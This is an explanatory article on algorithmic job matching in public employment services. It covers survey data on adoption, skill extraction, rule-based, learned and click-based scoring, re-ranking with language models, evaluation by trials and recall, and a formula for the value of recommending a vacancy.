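# Algorithmic job matching and the automation of career counselling

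## What are job-matching tools, and where do career advisers meet them?

Job-matching tools are programs that compare information about a jobseeker, such as a CV or a list of skills, with information about jobs. They then suggest vacancies to apply for, occupations to consider, or candidates an adviser could put forward to an employer. Most are recommender systems, which score many options for one person and show the highest scored, much as a streaming site picks films. Commercial job boards and many public bodies run them. Since about 2023 some employment agencies have also offered AI career assistants, which are chatbots that answer questions about careers and job search. These are built on large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own.

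An adviser is most likely to meet such tools in a public employment service (PES), the government agency that registers unemployed people, lists vacancies and helps people find work.

### What a public employment service does

Some of these agencies pay unemployment benefit as well as helping people into work, while others only help people into work. WAPES, the world association of such agencies, and two partners surveyed 78 services in 75 countries. WAPES's *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026), which draws on that survey, reports that 38% offer the full range of services, including income support and labour market programmes. Finland handed its employment services to the municipalities in January 2025, while Australia relied entirely on outside contractors until 2022. The OECD's *Reforms of active labour market policies to meet evolving labour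 market needs* (2026) found no clear evidence in favour of any one model. It also reported that the agencies' clients now include people with jobs who want or need to change them. An adviser may therefore be a civil servant, a council employee or a contractor's employee. In Britain the job title is work coach.

Public employment services follow a fairly similar sequence across European countries, according to *Opportunities of AI within PES processes and services* (Pieterson, 2025). The jobseeker registers and supplies a CV or similar document, and employers supply vacancies. The service then profiles the jobseeker, predicting how long the person will stay unemployed in order to decide what help to give. The next step is matching, the search for a suitable vacancy. If none turns up, the jobseeker moves on to career guidance, and the adviser records the agreed steps, such as a training course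 or a new kind of job to try for, in an individual action plan.

Much of this happens in a meeting. The adviser goes through the person's work history and any obstacles to getting a job, such as poor health, childcare or a missing certificate. They agree on what sort of work to look for, the adviser suggests vacancies or training, and later meetings check progress. Where benefit depends on active job search, the adviser has to check that too, which can take up most of the time available. Britain is an extreme but well-documented case. The National Audit Office's *Supporting people to work through jobcentres* (2025) reports 1.6 million people in the benefit group that gets the most support from the country's 646 jobcentres. It also reports 2,100 fewer work coaches than the ministry thought it needed, a shortfall of 10.9%, which leaves more than ninety such claimants for every coach in post.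 Jobcentres short of staff may cut the first meeting from 50 minutes to 30, according to the National Audit Office's *Work coach shortage leads DWP to reduce support for Universal Credit claimants*. Later appointments are shorter. Benefits and Work's *10 minute work coaches failing to help claimants, BBC reports* quotes a coach with 15 years' experience who says that the job amounts to "being a benefits policeman" and that every appointment lasts ten minutes.

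The pressure is milder elsewhere in Europe. *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 European public employment services in 2025. Of these, 20 had lost staff since 2023, and 24 named limited resources as a current challenge. The survey also covered how the services deliver each task to jobseekers.

| Task | Fully or mostly in person | Mixed | Fully or mostly digital |
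|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 1 | 20 | 11 |
| Profiling | 10 | 18 | 4 |
| Career guidance | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Matching to vacancies | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Individual action plan | 13 | 14 | 4 |

Some rows don't add up to 32 because a few services are missing from some tasks and Sweden appears twice under matching. Even so, matching has moved a long way towards self-service, while guidance and planning still mostly involve a person.

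Careers advisers outside these agencies do different work. A school adviser helps pupils choose subjects, courses or apprenticeships, often years before they apply for any job, so current vacancies are of little use. University careers services work closer to the labour market, with internships, employer visits and help with applications, but students come by choice. In private practice the client pays, or a former employer does after redundancies, and sessions can last an hour or more. None of these advisers normally has any say over the client's income, and few have a national vacancy database. The public service has both that influence and a database, which is a large part of why matching software has taken hold there.

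### What the tools are for

Large job boards carry more adverts than anyone can read. Their search boxes return adverts that contain the words typed in, but firms give the same job different titles, so a search can miss relevant jobs. Public employment services also list only some vacancies. Jalvingh and colleagues reported that the monthly number of vacancies employers notified to European services fell by 11.1% in 2024, and that the services' share of the job market has been shrinking for years.

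Jobseekers also misjudge their chances. Economists who ask unemployed people when they expect to find work, and then track when they do, generally find that they are too optimistic. Someone who expects an offer soon has little reason to look beyond their last occupation. Others may underestimate their chances and never apply for a job they could get, because they don't know that employers in that field hire people with their background.

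Both errors lead people to search too narrowly. A shop assistant who loses a job types "shop assistant" into the search box, although jobs in hotel reception and call centres use many of the same skills. A good adviser would point this out, but an adviser with ten minutes can consider only so many occupations, while software can compare one person with all of them. European governments have invested in digital platforms, matching algorithms and better data on online vacancies, according to the European Labour Authority (2024), which also noted continuing doubts about how well job matching works. The tools only provide information, so they cannot help someone whose problem is a lack of nearby jobs or childcare.

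### The tools by what they produce

- Some tools recommend vacancies. On Job Market Finland, the Finnish service's online platform, an algorithm compares skills and matches jobseekers with open positions.
- Others recommend occupations. The Flemish service's Beroepzoeker ("occupation finder") takes a free description in the user's own words and looks for occupations that fit it.
- A few recommend employers. La Bonne Boîte, a French public website, lists firms that its model expects to hire in a given occupation, whether or not they have advertised.
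- Candidate lists go to the adviser. In Slovenia a matching engine does the first pass on an employer's vacancy, and a trained adviser makes the final selection.
- Staff also get help with writing. The French service, France Travail, has a tool that automates responses to emails.
- Chatbots talk to jobseekers directly. Austria's Berufsinfomat, which went live in January 2024 on a model from OpenAI, suggests careers and training courses and refines them as the user types.
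- Profiling tools produce a prediction about a person. Estonia's OTT gives the adviser each jobseeker's probability of finding work and of becoming unemployed again, together with the ten factors that affect those probabilities most.

These categories overlap. A single system can use the same matching score (the number it gives to each pairing of a jobseeker with a vacancy) to rank vacancies for a jobseeker and jobseekers for a vacancy. Some tools fit none of the categories, such as the Spanish service's virtual-reality interview practice or Sweden's software that looks for discriminatory wording in job adverts.

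For an adviser, the more practical distinction is who sees the output. OTT's probabilities appear on the adviser's screen, and the adviser can overrule or ignore them. A jobseeker can follow the Berufsinfomat's suggestion without any adviser knowing. Pieterson found that European services see AI as a supplement to staff, and were drawn to profiling as a first project partly because a human still makes the decision.

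### How common they are

*A new dawn for public employment services* (Brioscú, Lauringson and colleagues, 2024) found that half of the public employment services in OECD countries used AI, most commonly to match jobseekers with vacancies. Several had done so for a decade. In the best recent count, the European survey of 2025, 19 of 32 services used AI and 17 had an AI chatbot.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Slovenia and Slovakia appear among the 17 services with an AI chatbot but not among the 19 that use AI, so at least 21 services use it in some form. *Trends in PES* (2026), a European Commission news article about the same survey, says 63% of services use AI for profiling or matching alone, but the survey report gives only 60% for AI of any kind. The worldwide survey by WAPES and its partners found that only 4% of services, about three out of 78, use "AI-enabled tools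 such as chatbots". The European survey found 17 services with AI chatbots, so the two surveys almost certainly did not count the same thing. Respondents probably disagree about whether an older statistical model, or a chatbot with scripted answers, is AI.

Sources also disagree about which use is most common. Brioscú and colleagues put matching first, whereas Pieterson found matching tools less common than tools for profiling and guidance. This is partly because Pieterson counted tools, so services with several tools had more influence on the ranking. The count, from late 2023, covered 34 tools at 11 services chosen for their plans or experience with AI. Of the 29 tools that served the services' main tasks, 13 were for career guidance, and nine of those came from the Flemish and Slovenian services. Sweden, France and Flanders had 17 of the 22 tools then in regular use. The tools have spread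 quickly since then, but a jobseeker's chance of encountering one still depends heavily on the country.

### How to tell whether a tool works

Services that run these tools tend to be pleased with them. Pieterson noted that the positive reports rested mostly on "soft" indicators, and that few if any services had carried out a complete evaluation linking their spending on AI to their goals.

Counting hires is an improvement, but it can mislead badly. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Not Just Taking Jobs* reported that hires through matching in South Korea rose 66% in one year. An excellent tool could produce that figure, but so could more people using the service, a good year for hiring, or crediting the software with hires that would have happened anyway. In Britain, the share of the most-supported claimants who moved into work each month fell from 9.7% in 2021-22 to 8.2% in 2023-24, according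 to the National Audit Office. A jobcentre that had introduced a useful tool between those years could easily have concluded that it did harm.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which jobseekers get the tool and which carry on as before. The two groups are therefore alike on average in age, skill, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured, and they face the same economy. If the group with the tool does better by more than luck would explain, the tool is the cause.

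Chance can hide a worthwhile gain in a small trial. If 8.2% of the comparison group find work in a month and the tool raises this to 8.7%, the gain is half a percentage point. With 5,000 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.55 points between two groups that got identical treatment (the standard error, √(2 × 0.082 × 0.918 / 5,000)), so the trial could easily miss the real effect. With 50,000 in each group, the standard error drops to about 0.17 points, and a half-point gain is much easier to detect. Small trials that find "no effect" on employment therefore often provide little evidence about whether a tool works.

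Trials of job recommendations have two further limits. Many people offered a tool never open it, so the average effect of the offer is smaller than the effect on those who use it. A simple trial also cannot detect displacement, in which people who get help gain at the expense of other jobseekers. If a jobseeker with the tool takes a job that someone in the comparison group would otherwise have had, the tool looks better than it is.

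Researchers also have to choose what to measure. A click shows that a title looked interesting. An application is a stronger sign because it takes effort, but it may simply replace another that the person would have sent anyway. Most people would define success as a hire, but researchers need to count all hires, not only those made through the platform. Effects usually shrink between clicks and hires. If recommended vacancies make up a tenth of a person's applications, and the tool makes those applications 20% more likely to succeed, total hires rise by about 2%. On a monthly rate of 8.2%, that is a rise of 0.16 percentage points, probably too small for even the trial with 100,000 people to detect, although the same trial could show a large, clear rise in clicks.

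Clicks and hires can also move in opposite directions. If a tool lists attractive jobs that a person has no hope of getting, the person will click on many of them and waste a lot of effort.

Researchers usually take a year's earnings from tax or social insurance records. This measure reflects how soon a person found work, their hours and pay, and whether the job lasted, and it is probably closest to what jobseekers care about. But it is noisy, and it is not available until more than a year after the trial begins, by which time the developers have often changed the tool.

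## How does software turn a CV and a job advert into a ranked list?

Most matching tools follow the same steps. They extract skills, job titles and practical constraints from the CV and the job advert and convert them into a form a computer can compare. They then score each pairing of jobseeker and vacancy, drop vacancies that are unsuitable for other reasons, and display those with the highest scores. The tools differ most in how they score. Some apply rules written by experts, and others learn from past hires or from other users' clicks. The newest use a large language model to process both texts.

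### Extracting skills and job titles

Some of the information is easy to process because people enter it in a form. Jobseekers who register with the French service state their preferred occupation, hours and type of contract, the lowest wage they would accept (the reservation wage), and their longest acceptable commute. Employers enter the same kind of details for each vacancy. CVs and the body of an advert are harder to process because people write them however they like.

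A shop assistant's CV might contain the sentence "served customers and cashed up every evening". The software has to identify this as a sentence about skills and then work out which skills it describes. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) describes a tool called SkillMatch that does this for US job adverts. One model picks out the sentences that state a skill, and the tool then matches each of those sentences to the closest entry in a standard list of skills. For the shop assistant's sentence, that entry might be "operate cash register".

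Standard lists of this kind come from an occupation taxonomy, an official catalogue of occupations and the skills they need. France has one named ROME. The European one, ESCO, has over 3,000 occupations, according to *Efficient Text Encoders for Labor Market Analysis* (2025). *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction* (2026) counts 13,890 skills at ESCO's most detailed level, each with a name and a short description. Once the CV and the advert are both described in these terms, a program can count how many of the required skills a person has, and an adviser can see which are missing.

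Job titles need the same treatment, and real ones are messy. Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025*, built a test from actual job applications and had to clean up titles such as "CLOSED - Clinical Trial Manager - Remote". The people cleaning the titles couldn't understand some of them without looking them up. An "OAE Evaluator", for example, may test people's hearing or assess educational qualifications.

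### Comparing texts by meaning

The shop assistant's sentence shares no words with "operate cash register", so a search for matching words would miss the link. Most current tools get round this with an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a text, made so that texts of similar meaning get similar numbers. The usual way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

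The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, treated as vectors, so that only their direction matters. With two-number embeddings, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

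A general-purpose language model already produces usable embeddings. Developers improve them for this task with contrastive learning, which trains the model on pairs of related texts so that their embeddings move closer together and those of unrelated texts move apart. Gasco and colleagues' competition supplied 15,000 pairs of related job titles in each of English, Spanish and German, according to *NLPnorth @ TalentCLEF 2025* (2025), a report by one of the entrants. The organisers generated the pairs automatically from ESCO.

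Labelled examples of skills are scarce, and developers have made up for this in two ways. *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction* describes generating artificial training sentences from ESCO's skill descriptions. The US project searched 100,000 real job adverts for the sentences most similar to each ESCO skill, kept those above a similarity threshold such as 0.9, and added them to ESCO's official wording, so the list also included employers' language.

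An adviser can see the reason for a taxonomy match, such as the candidate having four of the six required skills, but an embedding match shows only that two lists of numbers are close. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ConFit v3* that this lack of explanation, along with the difficulty of steering the results, has held back embedding-based matching in practice.

### How accurate the matching is

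Gasco and colleagues scored entrants by mean average precision. For each query, such as a job title, the software ranks all the candidate answers. A scorer goes down the list, notes at each correct answer what share of the list so far is correct, and then averages those shares. If the three correct answers are in places 1, 3 and 6, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is 0.72. The system's score is the mean over all queries, and a perfect system gets 1.

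In a 2025 competition, the best entrant scored 0.534 at finding equivalent job titles within English, Spanish and German, against 0.360 for the organisers' baseline. In the English part, about 33 of the 769 titles were correct for a typical query, so a random order would have scored about 0.04. The best systems therefore do far better than chance but still rank many wrong titles among the right ones. Predicting which skills go with a job title was harder, and the best score was 0.360. Skill prediction matters because CVs often leave out skills that anyone in the job would have.

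People also find it difficult to judge whether some job titles match. When reviewers checked the first round of human decisions, they changed 28.4% of them, and one annotator had made most of those they changed.

In the 2026 round, systems had to rank whole CVs for a given vacancy, a task closer to real matching. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 0.714 against a baseline of 0.383. The winner scored almost as well when matching English adverts to Spanish CVs (0.704), which is encouraging for anyone who advises migrants. But the test was small, with 40 vacancies and 476 CVs per language. The documents were also artificial, generated from patterns in real ones, and are probably tidier than what jobseekers upload.

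The accuracy of skill extraction is harder to measure. *Efficient Text Encoders for Labor Market Analysis* points out that older tests checked whether software had marked the right words in an advert, but not whether it had linked them to the right taxonomy entry. *Enhancing Job Matching* (2025) notes that SkillGPT, an early tool that used a large language model to summarise an advert and find the nearest ESCO entries, was released without a proper evaluation. In the paper's own experiments, one method worked best for occupations and another for skills, while no method was clearly best for qualifications. The section on mistakes covers how extraction errors affect jobseekers.

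### Scoring by rules

The oldest way to score a jobseeker against a vacancy is to compare what each wants with what the other offers, one criterion at a time. France Travail does this with ELISE, commercial software from WCC that several other public employment services also use. Its advisers use the tool to suggest vacancies to jobseekers and candidates to employers, and it also runs inside the online accounts of both groups.

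Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, built a simplified version for their research. Each criterion gets a value between 0 (unmet) and 1 (fully met), and the matching score is the weighted sum of these values. The table applies their published weights to three made-up vacancies for the shop assistant. Job A is in the same occupation, but she has half the required skills and it pays less than she will accept. Job B is in hotel reception and meets every criterion except occupation. Job C is in the same occupation and suits her skills, but it pays too little and is too far away.

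| Criterion | Weight | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0 | 0.332 |
| Skills | 0.332 | 0.166 | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| Geographic mobility | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reservation wage | 0.066 | 0 | 0.066 | 0 |
| Diploma, hours, driving licence, languages, experience (0.033 each) | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Type and length of contract | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
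| **Score** | **0.998** | **0.77** | **0.67** | **0.83** |

(The weights fall just short of 1 because of rounding.)

The job she cannot reach and would not accept ranks first, and Job B, which a good adviser might suggest, ranks last. Occupation and skills carry two thirds of the weight, so nothing else can make up for a different occupation.

In an earlier account of the same simplified score, *Designing labor market recommender systems*, Alfonso Naya, Bied and colleagues (2021) explain that a job also meets the occupation criterion if the service's experts have listed its occupation as close to the one the jobseeker wants. Job B would therefore score 1 if hotel reception were on that list for shop assistants, and 0.67 if it were not. Bied and colleagues add that the service's own formula allows more partial credit and screens out jobs on geographic grounds, which would probably remove Job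 C.

Rules need no data on past hires, they work for a person who registered this morning, and an adviser can explain the result to a client. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the same weights apply to everyone.

### Learning from past hires

A content-based model replaces the experts' weights with patterns in past data. It learns which combinations of jobseeker and job characteristics tend to end in a hire. The same French team built one called VADORE, using records from the Rhône-Alpes region for the first 48 weeks of 2019. The records cover about 1.18 million spells of job search, 516,776 vacancies and 75,744 hires. The team trained the model on 66,914 of the hires and tested it on the 8,830 from the last five weeks.

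VADORE uses far more information than the rule-based score. Its inputs for each vacancy include the text of the advert, the firm's description and size, how long the vacancy has been open and how many applications it has had. For each jobseeker, it uses work history, recent applications and personal characteristics such as age, sex and children.

Two neural networks do the conversion. One turns everything known about the person into a list of 872 numbers, and the other turns everything known about the vacancy into another list of 872. A table of weights called an affinity matrix then compares the lists. In symbols, the score for person *i* and vacancy *j* is

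S(*i*, *j*) = φ(*xᵢ*)ᵀ A ψ(*yⱼ*)

where φ and ψ are the two networks, *xᵢ* and *yⱼ* are the characteristics, and A is the affinity matrix. Each entry of A sets how much one number on the person's side counts when it meets one number on the vacancy's side.

In a small example, the person's list is (0.8, 0.1), for experience of driving and of office work, and the vacancy's is (0.9, 0.3), for delivery work and customer contact. The matrix gives driving a weight of 2 with delivery and 0.5 with customer contact, and gives office work a weight of 0 with delivery and 1 with customer contact. The score is 0.8 × (2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) + 0.1 × (0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3) = 1.59. The numbers in the real model don't have such clear labels, though the developers split the lists and the matrix into three blocks, for geography, skills and everything else.

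At first the networks and the matrix contain arbitrary values, and the scores are meaningless. Training corrects them with a rule called the triplet margin loss. Each step takes a jobseeker, the vacancy that person got, and another vacancy that the person did not get. The penalty is

max(0, η + S(other vacancy) − S(vacancy the person got))

where η is a fixed margin. If the margin is 1 and the job the person got scores 5.0, then another job at 3.5 brings no penalty, because the gap is already wide enough. Another job at 4.6 brings a penalty of 0.6. The training program then nudges all the weights in the direction that shrinks the penalty, and repeats this over many such trios. Comparing every hire with every other vacancy would take too long, so it draws a small random sample of the others.

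This trains the model to rank the right job above the wrong ones, but its scores have no natural unit. To convert a score into the probability that an application leads to a hire, Bied and colleagues fitted a curve relating score to success in 79,097 applications, of which 3,469 succeeded. On that curve, a score of 0 corresponds to a chance of about 1.6%, and a score of 22 to about 6%.

Treating every vacancy a person did not get as a wrong answer is a rough assumption, since the person never applied to most of them. Yu and colleagues found the same problem in a hiring company's recruitment records, where fewer than 0.05% of the possible pairs of CV and job had a label. They checked by hand the cases their model kept getting wrong and found that many of the "wrong" CVs looked stronger than the one the employer had accepted, probably because those candidates had never applied. When they removed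 these confusing cases, cutting the training set from 11,700 examples to 4,300, the model improved.

### Testing a learned score

The standard test for such a model is recall@k. For each person who found a job in a given week, the model ranks all the vacancies open that week, and recall@k is the share of people whose actual job is among their top *k*. A recall@10 of 30% means that three in ten people got a job that was in the model's top ten for them.

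VADORE's recall@100 was about 57.5% on the hires from the end of 2019, compared with about 5% for the simplified rule-based score. Even 5% is well above chance. Around 130,000 vacancies were open in the region in an average week, so a random hundred would contain the right one less than 0.1% of the time.

Most of VADORE's advantage comes from the extra information it uses, such as the text of the advert and the person's history. The experts' poor choice of weights explains only a small part of the gap. When the team kept the rule-based criteria and let a computer find the weights that best predicted hires, recall@100 stayed below 20%.

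A different type of model did better still. It combines many simpler models and uses explicit features, such as the distance between the person's home and the firm. But it took 10 seconds to produce one person's list, while VADORE took 0.07 seconds. About 611,000 jobseekers were active in the region in an average week. Producing their lists one after another would take VADORE about 12 hours and the more accurate model about ten weeks.

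Recall@100 also overstates any model's usefulness, because few people read a hundred recommendations. With five recommendations, the slower model's recall was almost 20%. Recall also counts jobs that people found without the model's help, so a model could score well without showing jobseekers anything new.

### Two good methods, two different lists

The rule-based score and VADORE produce lists that hardly overlap, although both seem like reasonable ways of finding someone a suitable job. Bied and colleagues compared them for 60,299 jobseekers and 18,873 vacancies in transport and logistics. On average, the vacancy that VADORE ranked first came 2,027th under the rule-based score, and the vacancy that the rules ranked first came 4,403rd under VADORE.

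Those averages somewhat exaggerate the difference between the two methods, because for a small group of jobseekers VADORE's top-ranked job met none of the stated criteria and ranked at the very bottom under the rules. The median is a fairer guide. For half of the jobseekers, VADORE's top-ranked job was 381st or better under the rules, which is in the top 2%. The rules' top-ranked job had a median rank of 3,093rd under VADORE, in the top 16%. Still, no jobseeker reads down to the 381st vacancy, so for most people the two methods give different advice.

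The two rankings differ because the rules favour jobs that fit what the person asked for, while VADORE favours jobs the person is likely to get. VADORE's first choices had a median rule-based score of 0.46, compared with 0.98 for the rules' first choices. The next section discusses which of these aims a list should follow, or how to combine them.

### Learning from other people's clicks

Some job boards have almost no data about their users except their clicks, which is enough for collaborative filtering. If two people have opened many of the same adverts, they probably have similar tastes, so an advert that one of them opened is a good suggestion for the other.

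The best-documented case is Platsbanken, the Swedish public employment service's job board and the largest in the country. In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) describe building a recommender for it with the service. The software starts from a table with a row for each user, a column for each vacancy, and the number of clicks in each cell. Almost every cell is empty. It then looks for a list of 128 numbers for each user and another for each vacancy, so that multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives a total close to 1 where the person clicked and close to 0 where they did not. This is VADORE's calculation without the affinity matrix. Unlike VADORE, the software is given no facts about the person or the job, so all 256 numbers come from the pattern of clicks.

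An empty cell may mean that the user saw the advert and didn't like it, but usually the user never saw it. The software therefore gives clicked cells more weight than empty ones, and still more if the user opened the advert several times. After fitting, it predicts a value for every empty cell and recommends the adverts with the highest values in the user's row.

Leaving out CVs was as much a legal decision as a technical one. Under the usual reading of European data protection law, the service could not use its registers of past jobs and personal characteristics in an everyday tool. The method is also easy to copy because it relies on click data, which any job board has.

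The method can't help people it has no data on. The Swedish system made recommendations only to people who had clicked on at least three different vacancies in the previous 30 days, so the method would be of little use to advisers who see people on their first day of unemployment. A vacancy that nobody has opened yet has no list of numbers either.

The system was good at predicting which vacancies people would look at. The researchers generated lists for everybody but showed them only to some. Among people who saw no recommendations, 3% opened the vacancy at the top of their hidden list on the day it would have appeared, compared with about 0.001% for a vacancy chosen at random. The section on trials covers whether people who saw the lists found more work.

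The Swedish data also give reason to doubt the rule-based approach. Among registered users without recommendations, only 11% of the vacancies they clicked on had the same code as the occupation they had told the service they wanted, and only 32% shared even the first digit, which marks the broadest grouping. Clicks are only a weak sign of interest, but a score that puts a third of its weight on the stated occupation would mark down most of the vacancies these people clicked on.

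### Having a language model read both texts

A large language model can assess the fit between an unedited CV and advert and give reasons. It can detect that a CV shows ten years of relevant work under an unfamiliar title, or that the advert is for a senior person and the applicant is a beginner. None of the other methods handles such cases well unless designed to.

The computation a language model needs limits how widely services can use it. In the recruitment data that Yu and colleagues used, a CV averaged 1,238 tokens (the words or pieces of words that such models process) and an advert 576. At those lengths, comparing one jobseeker with 130,000 vacancies would mean processing about 236 million tokens, and a service has hundreds of thousands of jobseekers. So developers first choose a shortlist with a method that needs less computation, then use the language model to put the shortlist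 in order, a step they call re-ranking.

In the 2026 competition that Gasco and colleagues ran, nine of the twelve teams in the official results re-ranked their initial search results. A typical system first searched by embedding, and often by keyword as well, since keywords catch exact terms such as the name of a certificate. It then merged the lists. One common method gives each item 1/(60 + its rank) on every list and adds these scores. An item that comes 3rd on one list and 10th on the other scores 0.030, so it ranks above one that comes 1st and 200th, which scores 0.020. Some teams then had a language model compare the top items side by side, and one ran them through a knockout-style tournament.

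The two best systems also used language models at the start, to rewrite each CV and advert as a structured summary before comparing them. The winner's summaries covered skills and tasks, which were compared with each job's responsibilities and seniority. The runner-up separated out work experience and added ESCO's map of related skills. These summaries serve the same purpose as older extraction methods, but language models interpret the text better.

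Yu and colleagues tested how much re-ranking adds by having language models reorder the 20 CVs that an embedding model rated best for each job. Because 20 CVs are too long to handle comfortably at once, the model sorts a few at the bottom of the list, moves up a few places, and sorts again until it reaches the top. They measured recall@10, here the share of accepted CVs that ended up in the top ten. A second pass improved it noticeably, and further passes added little.

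- The embedding model alone reached 62.3%.
- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both 2025 models, reached 65.3% and 65.4% with instructions but no special training.
- A much smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, reached 68.9% after training on this task.

These gains are modest, and the starting point is lower than it looks, because shuffling the 20 CVs at random would put an accepted one in the top ten up to half the time. On a second dataset, from a 2019 Alibaba competition, GPT-5 left recall almost unchanged and ranked the accepted CVs lower within the top ten than the embedding model had. The specially trained model beat the embedding model on both datasets.

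Part of the shortfall may come from the answers the researchers used to mark the models. If an employer accepted one candidate and a better one never applied, a model that prefers the better one is marked wrong. Such data make it hard to tell how well the best language models judge fit, and the figures may well understate their ability.

Several teams are training small models to imitate large language models, which cost more to run. In *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation*, Jouanneau, Jouffroy and Palyart (2026) had a large model grade how well people's skills fitted projects at Malt, a French company, and then trained a small, fast model to imitate the grades. They also hoped to avoid copying the biases in records of past decisions, though a model trained this way can pick up the larger model's biases instead. *LANTERN* (2025) uses the same approach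 to produce explanations as well as scores.

*NLPnorth @ TalentCLEF 2025* compared a classifier, embeddings and direct questions to a language model on the same tasks and concluded that the choice of method should depend on the task.

### Filtering and displaying the list

A vacancy with a high score may still not reach the jobseeker. Adverts close constantly, and tools remove the closed ones. For one of their experiments, Bied and colleagues picked 15 vacancies per person to be sure that ten would still be open when the email went out. The Swedish system retrained every night on the latest 30 days of clicks, then removed expired adverts and anything the person had already opened before showing the list the next day. It also left out vacancies with more than 200 clicks in the month, about 15% of the total, to avoid sending everybody to the same popular jobs.

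Strict filters can leave jobseekers with few or no recommendations. In a 2023 experiment, Bied and colleagues tried to produce ten recommendations per person using the French service's own formula, including its exclusions. It returned no vacancies for 15.4% of jobseekers and fewer than ten for 49%. The researchers' simplified score always fills the list, but some of the jobs will be ones the person has ruled out. If a client gets an empty list, an adviser could check whether a short maximum commute or a high minimum wage is responsible.

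The last step is to show the list on screen. The French experiments showed jobseekers two adverts and asked them to rate them, then added three more, then offered an optional page with the remaining five. Some participants also saw stars next to the first two adverts, showing how well each matched their preferences and how likely they were to get the job. Platsbanken put its recommendations at the bottom of the welcome page and of each advert, under the title "Suggestions for you". Each suggestion gave the job title, employer and location. Users had to press a "show more" button to see more than the first four.

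## What should a list of recommended jobs aim for?

A jobseeker cares both about getting a job and about liking it. Recommending a job is no use if the employer would never hire the jobseeker or the jobseeker would turn it down. Neither VADORE nor the French service's rule-based score can account for the trade-off between the chance of being hired and how much the jobseeker would like the job.

Many commercial tools predict what users will do next on the site. Bied and colleagues list several examples, including Indeed's recommender, which predicts clicks and applications, LinkedIn's, which predicts applications and saved adverts, and CareerBuilder's, which predicts applications. Job boards have plenty of data on these actions, and employers often pay the boards by the click. Economists who test tools with public employment services have more often aimed for hires.

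### What clicks, applications and hires leave out

An application is a stronger sign of interest than a click, but it shows only that the person thought applying was worth the effort, not how worthwhile they thought it was. If someone applies for two jobs, one with a one in ten chance of an offer and the other with a one in a hundred chance, a model trained on applications would treat them as equally good suggestions. Hires show where people ended up, including people who took the first offer because their money was running out.

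More applications don't always lead to more people finding work. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) reports a French trial in which suggesting related occupations to jobseekers who were not pessimistic about their prospects raised their applications to advertised jobs by 11%, but did not measurably increase how many found work.

Economists call this the inversion problem, because the software would have to work backwards from what people do to what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) studied it for online platforms in general in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, and found that maximising engagement can work against users' interests but doesn't always. The size of the gap in job matching is therefore an empirical question. Bied and colleagues tried to measure it, which first required defining what a recommendation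 is worth.

### Putting a value on a vacancy

Their model follows a jobseeker who comes across vacancies one at a time and decides whether to apply for each. Applying has a cost *k*, such as an evening spent on a cover letter. Rejection has a further cost *R*, which is the discouragement. The hiring probability is *p*, and *G* is how much better off the person would be in the job than if they went on searching. Applying is worthwhile if

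*p* × *G* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *R*

The left side is the expected gain. The right side is the certain cost of applying plus the cost of a rejection, weighted by its probability. Dividing by *p* gives the least attractive job worth applying for:

*G* > (*k* + (1 − *p*) × *R*) / *p*

Suppose an application costs the shop assistant from the last section the equivalent of €20 and a rejection €10. If she has a 10% chance of being hired, she should apply for any job that would leave her at least €290 better off. At a 2% chance, the threshold rises to €1,490. So she may be right to ignore an advert for an attractive job if she is unlikely to get it.

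No software can observe *G* exactly, because people have tastes that their records don't show. The model treats this unseen part as random, with a bell-shaped logistic distribution, so the software can only estimate *a*, the probability that the person will apply. If she doesn't apply, the recommendation has gained her nothing and cost her nothing. If she does, it has gained her the amount by which the job clears her threshold, multiplied by *p*. Averaging over all her possible tastes gives the value of showing her the vacancy:

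value = *p* × [−log(1 − *a*)]

The formula uses the natural logarithm and omits a constant that is the same for every vacancy, so its values are meaningful only when compared with each other. The term in brackets is close to *a* when *a* is small, but it grows faster. It is 0.105 at *a* = 0.1 and 2.3 at *a* = 0.9. Someone who is almost certain to apply probably wants the job very much.

The table applies the formula to three new vacancies for the shop assistant, with made-up probabilities. Vacancy A is on the shop floor of a famous fashion brand, B is in hotel reception, and C is night work in a warehouse.

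| Vacancy | Hiring probability (*p*) | Chance of applying (*a*) | −log(1 − *a*) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.357 | 0.0071 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.163 | 0.0098 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.0051 |

A tool that predicts applications would put the fashion job first, and one that ranks by hiring probability would put the warehouse job first. The formula puts hotel reception first, because she would quite like that job and has a reasonable chance of getting it.

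A simpler rule, *p* × *a*, is the chance that she both applies and gets the job. It also puts B first, at 0.0090 against 0.0060 for A and 0.0050 for C. This rule can rank jobs wrongly when someone is very likely to apply. A vacancy with *p* = 0.02 and *a* = 0.60 gives a lower chance of a hire than one with *p* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.14 (0.012 against 0.014), but has a higher value (0.0183 against 0.0151).

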